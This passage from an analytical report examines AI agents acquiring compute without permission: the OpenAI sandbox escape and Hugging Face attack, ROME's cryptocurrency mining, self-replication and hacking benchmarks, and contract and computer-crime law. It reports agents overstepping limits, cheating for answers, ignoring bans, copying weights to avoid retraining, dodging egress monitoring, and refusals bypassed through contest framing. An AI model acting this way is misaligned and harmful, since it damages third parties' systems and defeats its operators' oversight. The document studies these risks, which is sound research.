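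The link with unsolved tasks may also be due to time. Agents tend to work longer on hard tasks, which may have given them more chances to leave the sandbox. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. It could test this explanation by giving agents equal time on possible and impossible tasks and comparing how often they leave the sandbox.

The agents had also worked out a way to generate correct answers for every task within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the METR investigation. They believed that a second check would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had no such check, but the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how it worked. The fact that they continued after finding the answers is therefore not strong evidence that they wanted more access than the task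 required. It would be stronger evidence of a wider goal if agents kept taking over machines after learning that the answer alone was enough.

METR examined the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 cited access to the scoring system or information about it, 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 cited a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could have several reasons, so the last figure does not show that most agents valued resources for their own sake. AI agents classified the reasons, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

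Some individual records do look like resource-seeking. One agent obtained credentials for a cloud compute service and reasoned that no rule on the message board stopped it from finding out what those credentials could access. Another hoped to gain general capabilities that might be useful to its peers. But the agent that handed out much of the work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it learned that the company's systems were unconnected to its test, although its record ends soon afterwards.

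Several agents were also willing to give up resources. One with a very large budget left agreed to end its run so that others could learn about the scoring system. It had already seen the answer to its task and thought its chances were close to zero. An agent trying to keep as much compute as possible would have had little reason to agree.

The simplest form of the reward explanation also fits such sacrifices poorly, because they benefited other agents' tasks. OpenAI suggests that the agents got into the habit of helping during training, when they earned rewards by working together through an official tool. It found that agents in training sometimes improvised other channels even when that tool was switched off. A good test would compare this model with one trained the same way but without the teamwork.

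METR found that agents often recognised that their actions were outside the task, but this rarely stopped them, so a misunderstanding of the task explains very little of their behaviour. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. A third kept using stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

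It is harder to assess whether the agents were imitating their training text. Agents that have read about hackers might well act like them when given a hacking task. Researchers could test this by placing an equally useful open machine within agents' reach during a task unrelated to security. The May case is some evidence against a purely hacking-related cause, because those agents were looking for a missing file.

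The agents imitated one another. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. They had read the same messages and were mostly copies of the same model, so their decisions were not independent. A few early agents may have led the rest to join.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial coding product. Their tendency to compromise systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the set-up and did not come from a goal so strong that instructions would hardly affect it. The experiments do not show whether the agents no longer had a tendency to cheat or only behaved better under instructions that made the limits clear.

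The evidence about training comes mostly from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the incident as a familiar problem. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the records, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. To settle how the behaviour arose in this case, outside researchers would need versions of the model from different stages of training and permission to run them again on repaired tasks.

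### Why ROME mined is still unknown

The ROME team describes the mining and the outside connection as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that they helped the agent towards some end, but the team also says that the agent's tasks did not need them. An outside connection might help an agent download something, but it is much harder to see how mining would help it pass a software test.

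Reinforcement learning does not readily explain a useless action either. Suppose 40% of episodes succeed, whether or not the agent mines. Training reinforces actions that come with better-than-usual results, so on average it would neither encourage nor discourage mining. Mining could still spread if the first few episodes that included it succeeded by chance. If mining slowed the work so that only 35% of the episodes with mining succeeded, training would tend to remove it.

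Imitation is a plausible alternative. The team trained ROME on about a million collections of code from GitHub, on examples built from command-line sessions in developer forums, and on records of stronger models at work. That much material almost certainly includes mining programs and instructions for remote connections. The agent might have lost track of its task and repeated a sequence of commands it had learned in training. The team could check whether the commands in its logs closely match anything in the training data, and whether a model trained without that material still mines.

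Comparing the model with its version from before reinforcement learning would also help test the team's explanation. If the earlier version mined just as often on the same tasks, reinforcement learning did not cause the behaviour. If mining appeared only later and became steadily more common, the team's explanation would look much stronger. The team reports that the violations came and went across several runs, but gives no rate for any stage of training.

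The set-up must have been faulty somehow, because traffic from the training servers reached both the internal network and outside networks. This fault explains how the agent was able to mine cryptocurrency, but not why it did so.

The most useful missing detail may be the wallet address, which a mining program normally needs to receive its earnings. An address copied from a public tutorial would suggest imitation, and one that came with an installed package would suggest that a criminal was responsible. The evidence that the agent had a goal of gaining resources would be far stronger if it had created a new wallet, saved the key somewhere it could find again and used the same wallet in later episodes. The mining program's settings, if the team kept them, should contain the address.

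## Tests of whether agents can and will acquire compute

Researchers can put agents in a prepared situation many times and count what they do, whereas outsiders cannot rerun the ROME or OpenAI incidents. To measure ability, researchers in some experiments tell an agent to take over a machine and copy itself there; to measure tendency, others give an agent an ordinary job and let it decide how much compute to use. Neither kind of experiment requires the agent to get past a real host that could decline a payment, ask for identification or close the account, so an agent could score highly on both and still fail to obtain compute outside the laboratory.

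### RepliBench and the skills it tested separately

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested leading models since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, success rates on its self-replication tests, which used simplified versions of real tasks, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* lists obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks among the tasks on which models improved, all in controlled environments. The 60% figure is for self-replication tests in general, not for identity checks alone.

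RepliBench, the institute's 2025 set of replication tests, covers four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the systems that hold them, getting the model running on new compute, and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the tests. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

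One success in ten attempts is a generous standard. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each of ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 6.7%. The standard may be fair for breaking into a machine, since an attacker can often keep trying, but it is too generous for an identity check, because a host that spots a false document can close the account and watch for the next attempt.

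RepliBench also scored each skill separately. An agent with a 50% chance of success in each of the four areas would succeed in all four in about 6% of attempts, assuming that success in one area did not affect the others. Pan and colleagues tested a longer sequence of steps in 2025, but they gave the agent direct access to the second machine. An agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts.

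### Hacking and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a test in which, unlike in earlier tests, the agent first had to break into the second machine. The machine ran a small web application with one deliberate weakness. The researchers told the agent to get in, find login details, and set up a model and its agent software there without human help. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests.

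| Model | Working copies in runs the model did not refuse | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
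| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

Only the Qwen agents copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, so those agents had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore how often it succeeded in hijacking a machine and installing another company's model on it.

An agent has acquired compute once it controls the second machine, whether or not it then installs a model. The targets were easy to break into, and Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control in all 36 of its runs, although it produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.5 also gained control every time. The later Claude models improved mainly at transferring the weights and getting the copy to run. An agent that needed only a different network address, as OpenAI's agents did at Modal, could have stopped after the break-in.

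The success rates that Air and colleagues emphasise leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. Excluding these runs makes sense for measuring ability, but the rate over all runs is a better guide to what happens when someone simply tells a model to do the task. Refusals also offer limited protection. The researchers found that presenting the task as a security contest or safety evaluation could get round them, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it to stop refusing.

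### How long the chains were

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the state of a machine that an agent had taken over, started a new run from it and gave the copy a different target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of these second-stage runs and 6% of third-stage runs, again excluding refusals. If the stages are independent, an agent with one attempt at each would complete all three about once in 1,000 tries. Including refusals, the figure is nearer one in 11,000. A real agent could retry after a failure, which would raise its chances considerably.

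In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first server, and it broke into the second and started a copy of itself there, which did the same to the third, and so on. The chain reached the fourth server in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. A single chain shows that this is possible but not how often it would succeed.

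Some agents downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. A company that watched only for large files leaving its own servers would have missed these downloads.

RepliBench's results are now out of date as a guide to how well agents can copy themselves. Air and colleagues combined the kinds of steps that RepliBench had scored separately into one sequence, and used models released up to a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the 2026 success rates probably understate current ability too. But the newer experiment does not supersede RepliBench's results on obtaining compute from a host and passing identity checks, because its agents got their compute by breaking into machines.

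### How far the targets resembled real machines

The test applications had types of weakness that are common in real software, but in almost every other way they were easier to attack than usual. Each had a single weakness that was simple to exploit, and none had a firewall for web traffic, a limit on repeated requests or a system for detecting intruders. Each also stored login details for the machine it ran on, which Air and colleagues say real applications rarely expose in this way.

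The instructions also named the targets, so the agents did not have to find them. Every target had graphics processors with enough memory for the model, and enough disk space for its weights, which take up about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B. Few servers on the public internet have such processors. Air and colleagues think finding one that is both reachable and easy to break into is probably the main obstacle to replication outside tests.

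As with stolen model keys, copies on hijacked machines multiply only if each one produces more than one other before someone removes it. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Making a copy took between 30 and 60 minutes, so an agent could spend almost all of that time searching for new machines. Growth would depend mainly on how quickly it could find vulnerable machines with the right processors, which the experiment did not measure.

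### Extra copies under load

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured agents' tendency to copy themselves when doing so would help with a task but nobody had mentioned copying. It tested 21 agents built on 18 models, some of which were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each agent was a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software can start and stop copies of a service on command. Requests were arriving too fast, and the agent had to bring its workload back to a healthy level.

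Each service started with one copy and needed three. Zhang and colleagues ran ten trials per agent in each scenario and defined an agent's overuse rate as the share of trials in which it exceeded three copies. Claude Sonnet 4 never did, while Qwen-2.5-72b did every time, adding an average of 6.6 copies when two were enough.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half the agents have "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". This conclusion depends on what counts as pronounced. In the overload scenario, 14 of the 21 agents went beyond three copies at least once in ten trials, but only seven did so in at least half their trials.

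"Self-replication" is also the wrong word for what the agents built on Claude or GPT models did, because their copies all called the same hosted model. "Spawning" is more accurate, and it took a single command.

The agent's role allowed this spawning. The operator had made it responsible for the workload and given it the means to add copies. The instructions set no maximum and did not say that three copies would be enough, so an agent had to discover that by trial. Going straight to five may be wasteful, but an engineer with an overloaded service might well do it and remove the surplus later. As with automatic scaling, the extra copies would have been unauthorised if the operator had set a limit of three.

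The same results appear in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), which describes the help the agents received. Their instructions pointed them to a manual on operating the cluster, and they could obtain full administrator rights if necessary. One log shows an agent opening a file named "scale_command" among its tools. Agents given this help did not come up with the idea of making copies by themselves.

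### When the instructions forbade it

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing unauthorised acquisition when they added a ban to the overload task, telling four agents that they were "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources". In another version, they kept the ban and also said that any agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. The table gives the share of trials in which each agent made at least one new copy.

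| Agent | No ban | Ban | Ban and shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32b without reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues' figures show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating after the ban, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made two new copies in every trial, as it had before. This contradicts their statement that the Claude models "complied perfectly, ceasing all replication". The overuse rate excludes Claude Sonnet 4's copies because it counts only copies beyond three.

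The overall risk score also doesn't depend on whether copying was banned. It equals *R* × (*O* + *C*) / 2, where *R* is the share of trials with at least one new copy, *O* is the overuse rate and *C* is the total number of copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 0.05 without the ban, among the lowest results for any agent that made copies. Its *R*, *O* and *C* are the same under the ban, so its score would still be 0.05, although it disobeyed an instruction in every trial. A measure of unauthorised use would have to count every copy made after the ban.

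Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour may be defensible. Any running service uses cluster resources, so nobody could follow the ban literally, and the agent may have read it as an instruction not to disturb other people's services. The ban also conflicted with the task, since the intended solution was to add copies. A clearer test would set a maximum, such as two copies, and let the agent ask a person for more.

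The evidence that a shutdown threat makes agents break rules is weak. Zhang and colleagues rely on o4-mini, which made copies in two of ten trials under the ban alone and three of ten with the threat added. It made more than three copies in two of the trials with the threat and none of those without it. If the threat had no effect and there were two such trials among the 20, both would be in the threat group by chance about 24% of the time. The other three agents made copies as often with the threat as without it.

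### A service that keeps losing copies

In the second scenario, an automated process kept removing copies of the agent's service to free resources on the cluster. The agent's instructions said that this might happen and that its main mission was to keep the service available. To pass, the agent had to create a separate service that the process would not shrink.

Several agents behaved very differently from the way they had under load:

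| Agent | Overuse under load | Overuse when losing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% |

A model's result in one scenario is therefore a poor predictor of its result in another. Claude Sonnet 4 would pass a safety check based on the first scenario but fail one based on the second.

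*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February update of the Shanghai report, presents the second scenario as a new experiment, but the results are the ones in Zhang and colleagues' paper. The update tests newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, only for other risks. The three publications therefore amount to one study of models from mid-2025 and do not confirm one another.

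The update's logs show that Qwen-2.5-72b repeatedly tried to raise its shrinking service to nine copies, so its recorded overuse of 0% is not a sign of restraint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a new service with three copies, which should have been enough. It then saw that the old service was still shrinking, apparently took this to mean the new one had not worked, and created another. As in the DN42 case, the agent used extra compute because it misjudged what it had already done.

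Liu and colleagues call the creation of a separate service an "escape". The agent was working against a process that was trying to reclaim resources, which makes this scenario closer to unauthorised acquisition than the first. But its instructions defined the task as complete once the service stayed available "despite these ongoing reductions", so an agent that did nothing would have failed. The result shows how agents resolve a conflict between their task and the cluster's limits when the instructions favour the task, but it is not evidence that they wanted to survive.

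Zhang and colleagues defend their simple scenarios by comparing them to crash tests, which also leave out most of what happens on a road. They add that many individual developers run agents on their own clusters with few access controls, and they mention a misconfigured agent that endlessly added copies on a user's cluster. This is a good argument for using the overload test to measure waste. However, everyone agrees that a crash test measures damage, while adding copies to an overloaded service is often the right thing to do.

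### Rare behaviour and small tests

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. That is compatible with the Shanghai results, because the scenarios in those tests prompted the copying. A 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues cite also produced copying attempts, after Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group.

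Small tests can miss rare behaviour. If an agent would take compute without permission in one run out of a thousand, ten trials would miss it 99% of the time, but a developer that ran it 50,000 times could expect about 50 cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never broke the ban in its trials, but its true violation rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers would need about 300 trials without a violation to lower that limit to 1%.

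In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a stranger's container in an incident that involved tens of thousands of runs. This was not self-replication, so it does not contradict the institute's finding. But it does show that a lack of spontaneous copying in tests is weak evidence that agents will leave other people's compute alone.

### Whether real hosts would let an agent succeed

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies on how well their results would carry over to real use, and gave none the top rating. The review calls the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. It covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the 2026 hacking experiments. Those experiments would remove some of the doubt, since the copying plainly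 worked, but not the doubt about whether results on artificial targets carry over to real use.

There are real cases of an agent renting compute on its operator's existing account (DN42) and of hijacking (the container at Modal). There is much less evidence on whether an agent could open and keep its own account at a host that checks identity. The Palisade researchers rented the servers for their four-machine chain themselves, and the agents in the Shanghai tests worked on a cluster that was already running, so neither experiment tested this.

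To keep running without an operator, an agent would also need an income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a conceptual paper, notes that today's agents normally depend on compute that an operator provides. Air and colleagues put the rent for a server that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy would have to earn between $720 and $1,440 every 30 days to cover it. Their experiment did not test whether a copy could earn that much.

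At a host with no identity check, such as Conway Cloud, the money may be the harder part.

Researchers cannot responsibly send agents to deceive real hosts, and Uuk and colleagues warn that this kind of restriction may make tests of the most dangerous abilities less realistic. A host could partly solve this problem by agreeing to a trial on its own systems. Its managers would know about the trial, but the staff who review new accounts would not, and the screening software would run as usual. The researchers could then record how many accounts the agents opened, how long each stayed open and how much compute it provided. Those figures would be better evidence of whether agents can acquire compute than another success rate on a prepared target.

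### How safety frameworks use the results

Several developers have published safety frameworks that specify which test results should lead to stronger safeguards or a delayed release. In Shanghai AI Lab's framework, a model's safety score is one minus its risk score, and a model below the proposed warning line of 0.4 should have stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. Several Qwen models fell below the line in the overload test, while Claude Sonnet 4 was far above it. Claude Sonnet 4 would have fallen below it in the second scenario, where its risk score of 0.95 gives a safety score of 0.05.

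Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks listed autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards. The concern was that a replicating agent would be hard to contain. An operator can stop an ordinary agent by shutting down one server, but if an agent has spread to other people's machines, someone has to find and disable every copy. A framework based on ability also lets a company act before any model has shown an inclination to spread.

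Anthropic and OpenAI have both since reduced the role of replication tests, according to Air and colleagues (May 2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication from the abilities the company tracks to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

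The companies made these changes while models were rapidly improving at the tests, though the timing does not show why. One argument for the changes is that delaying a closed model would not remove the ability, because anyone can download Qwen3.6-27B, which can already copy itself to an easy target. Another is that a threshold for replication would miss an agent that rents or hijacks servers without copying its model. But stronger models are more likely to get past real defences, and under the policy versions that Air and colleagues describe, a jump like the one from 6% to 81% across three Claude models would not by itself trigger ASL-3 or, at OpenAI, delay a release. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI still lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, so they have a reason to keep running the tests.

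## What contracts and law can reach

A safety framework binds only the developer that adopts it. Most people who run agents have never adopted one, so only their hosts' contracts and the general law apply to them. An agent cannot owe money or go to prison, so contracts and laws can influence it only through the people and companies behind it.

### The argument for relying on terms of service

The large hosts have no general rule against agents acquiring compute. They could defend that choice with the following argument:

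1. An agent is not a party to the host's contract, but its operator is.
2. The operator answers for whatever the agent does.
3. The threat of suspension or a large bill makes operators careful.
4. Careful operators keep their agents within the rules.
5. The host's rules therefore govern agents.

The same reasoning works well enough for employees. A company that rents servers is responsible for what its engineers do, even though none of them personally signed the host's agreement. This reasoning also means the host doesn't have to decide whether software can understand a rule.

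The argument holds only if the host can find the operator. Hosts that take stablecoin payments from anonymous software may not have the customer's name, and nobody can enforce the terms against a customer who signed up under an invented name. When a thief uses a stolen account, the host's contract is with the victim. The AWS clause on account activity gives account holders a strong reason to guard their keys, but the thief has not agreed to any terms and does not receive the bill.

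In other cases the injured party had no contract with the operator. The Modal customer whose container OpenAI's agents took over had no agreement with OpenAI about using the container. No outside host could have suspended OpenAI for what its agents did, because the agents started on OpenAI's own servers.

A defender of the argument can reply that contracts form chains. Hoody requires its customers to follow its own usage rules and those of the companies that supply its servers and AI models. Many hosts forbid attacks on anyone's computer, so an agent that hijacks a stranger's machine from a rented server usually breaks some contract. But the right to enforce that contract normally belongs to the host the attack came from, which may not know about it. Hoody does not proactively monitor what customers store or run, but acts on reports, automated signs of network abuse and complaints from its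 suppliers. Reid and colleagues describe the general problem as failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach".

The threat of a bill also makes operators careful only about losses they expect to bear. Suppose an unrestricted key gives an agent a 5% chance each year of running up a bill like the DN42 operator's $6,531, and an afternoon spent restricting the key would cut that chance to 1%. Restricting the key would save the operator about $261 a year on average. If the same accident would also cost strangers $50,000 that they could never recover, the restriction would save everyone together about $2,261 a year, but the operator would still save only $261.

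A host's own claim for a breach can be small. For most breaches, the AWS liability cap limits the claim to an amount based on the customer's past payments. A customer who used free accounts to get round the quotas may have paid nothing, so the limit would be zero unless AWS could show that the avoided fees were due. Suspension is therefore the more useful threat, although it matters far less to someone with many other free accounts than to a business whose website runs on the suspended account.

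Even a careful operator may fail to control an agent. OpenAI had skilled security staff and its reputation at stake, and its agents still broke out of their sandboxes. A contract gives an operator a reason to limit its agents, but it doesn't put those limits in place. This incentive works best when the operator is a known, paying customer whose agent acts through the customer's own account. That covers most renting and much spawning, but the incentive does little to prevent hijacking.

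### Whose purchase it is

The operator is responsible for an agent's purchases partly under the host's contract and partly under general law. The contract covers activity on an existing account. General law matters more when the agent makes a new agreement, for example by opening an account with a host the operator has never used.

American law accepted automated contracts long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what either had done. A host's sign-up page and a customer's AI agent both fit the definition of an electronic agent.

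The law is less clear about whom a contract made by a program binds. Section 9 of the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was that person's act. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made through electronic agents only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither law gives a test for whether a person is bound when a program goes beyond its instructions. The 1999 Act's drafters treated programs as tools, like a telephone, but they foresaw that some might one day act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt the law.

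Under the older rule of apparent authority, courts make a company honour a deal that its employee had no permission to make if the company's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe the employee had permission. For example, if a restaurant always sends the same cook to the market and the cook buys fish, the restaurant can't refuse to pay because it had privately told the cook to buy vegetables.

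The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not as legal agents. Apparent authority can therefore apply to an AI agent only by analogy. The analogy is close in the DN42 case, because the operator supplied a working key and AWS could not see any private limit on its use. It is weaker if an agent opens an account with a new host in its operator's name, because the operator has done nothing that the host could rely on. The host would have to argue that it was enough for the operator to give the agent a payment card and let it act freely.

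An operator can also accept a purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. An operator who learns about the $15 server and keeps using it has probably accepted the contract. Shutting the server down immediately and complaining puts the operator in a better position, though the clause on account activity would still apply to an existing AWS account.

Under the United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), the other party to a contract may not rely on an automated action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the operator did not expect it. An agent's order for 10,000 servers from an account that normally runs one might therefore not bind the operator. The DN42 operator would probably still have had to pay, because an order for five large servers looks ordinary. The model law has no force until a country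 enacts it.

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court upheld the original contracts. To decide whether one side had known about the mistake, it looked at what the programmer had known, because the program followed its code exactly. This method is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because the developer trained it, the operator wrote the instructions, and neither may have considered the purchase.

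Card law is unlikely to protect the operator either. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, but the statute does not count use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority as unauthorised. The statute was written for people, but an operator who gave an agent the card would have trouble arguing that the agent's use was unauthorised.

### When breaking the rules is a crime

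Breaking a host's rules is normally just a breach of contract. In the United States, the main law that can make it a crime is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 (18 U.S.C. § 1030). It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who exceeds authorised access, and in doing so obtains information.

The Act protects computing time less than it protects information. A person exceeds authorised access, as the Act defines it, by using permitted access to obtain or alter information that they are not entitled to obtain or alter. A researcher who runs fifty jobs where the rules allow ten has taken processing time, which the definition does not mention. A separate offence covers access with intent to defraud, but it excludes cases where the person took only the use of the computer, worth no more than $5,000 in a year. At $2 an hour, a hijacked server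 would have to run for 2,500 hours, or about 104 days, to reach that figure. The exclusion does not apply to the other offences, so someone who breaks into the server and reads its files can still face charges, however little computing time they use.

Mining can also count as damage, which the U.S. Code defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A miner that slows a server until its owner cannot use it would seem to meet that definition. Selling stolen passwords with intent to defraud is a separate offence, which may cover some sellers of stolen model keys.

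The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, searched a licence-plate database that, according to the Congressional Research Service, he could use only for law enforcement. On 3 June 2021 the Court ruled for him 6–3. According to SCOTUSblog, it held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his improper reason for searching it did not violate the Act.

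The majority called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry" (quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*). It reasoned in part that punishing every breach of a computer-use policy would turn "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" into criminals. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the Court did not say how a wrongdoer has to get past the gate, which leaves some doubt about whether a rule that exists only on paper counts as a gate.

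Federal prosecutors have since adopted a cautious reading. The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a charging policy last updated in May 2022, rules out prosecutions based solely on breaking the terms of a web service open to the general public, including services that let people register "without human intervention", as most cloud hosts do. It also gives fictional accounts and forbidden pseudonyms as examples of contract violations that do not cancel a user's authorisation.

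If the owner expressly revokes permission in writing and the defendant receives and understands the notice, the Department of Justice treats later access as unauthorised. A customer who sends an agent back to Hoody under another name after being banned therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who only opened too many accounts. Prosecutors may also charge someone who has an account on a shared computer but enters another user's account. The policy is guidance for government lawyers and gives defendants no rights, so a later administration could change it.

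The table assumes that the operator deliberately ordered each act.

| What the operator orders | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Starting more jobs than a cluster's written rules allow | Breach of the centre's rules |
| Opening twenty free accounts at a public host | Breach of contract, with fraud law a possibility if the agent lies about who is signing up |
| Returning under a new name after a written ban | Breach of contract and possibly unauthorised access |
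| Using another researcher's login | Unauthorised access |
| Entering a stranger's server with a password found online | Unauthorised access, and computer fraud if there is intent to defraud and the use is worth over $5,000 a year |

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A federal appeals court first applied the CFAA to an AI agent in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can find and buy goods on a user's behalf. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon blocked Comet's digital fingerprint, Perplexity released an update to evade the block, and Amazon then sent a cease-and-desist letter and sued.

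On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. She relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which a company kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon's refusal decided the matter, even if the users had agreed.

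The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the software works, which was the basis for the court's reasoning. The browser runs on the user's machine and is the only part that contacts Amazon. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The judges concluded that the user, with the assistant's help, accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity does not.

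Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers actively directed the assistant. The court replied that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the ruling as correct on both the law and the technology.

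The decision is narrow. It concerned a temporary order made before trial, and ZwillGen points out that the judges did not decide whether the access was unauthorised or whether a developer could ever control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing a computer. They also left open claims outside the CFAA and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's power to regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon might sue the users instead if they are the ones accessing its site.

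Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeal court that its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law, not hacking law.

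For compute, the agent's design now matters a great deal. An agent that runs on a user's laptop and reaches a host through the user's own connection resembles Comet. Under the court's reasoning, the user is accessing the host, and the company that supplied the agent probably isn't. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's machines, which sent the traffic, so an injured company could argue that OpenAI's computers gained entry in a way that Perplexity's had not. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools use. That advice may reduce a company's liability without making the agent safer.

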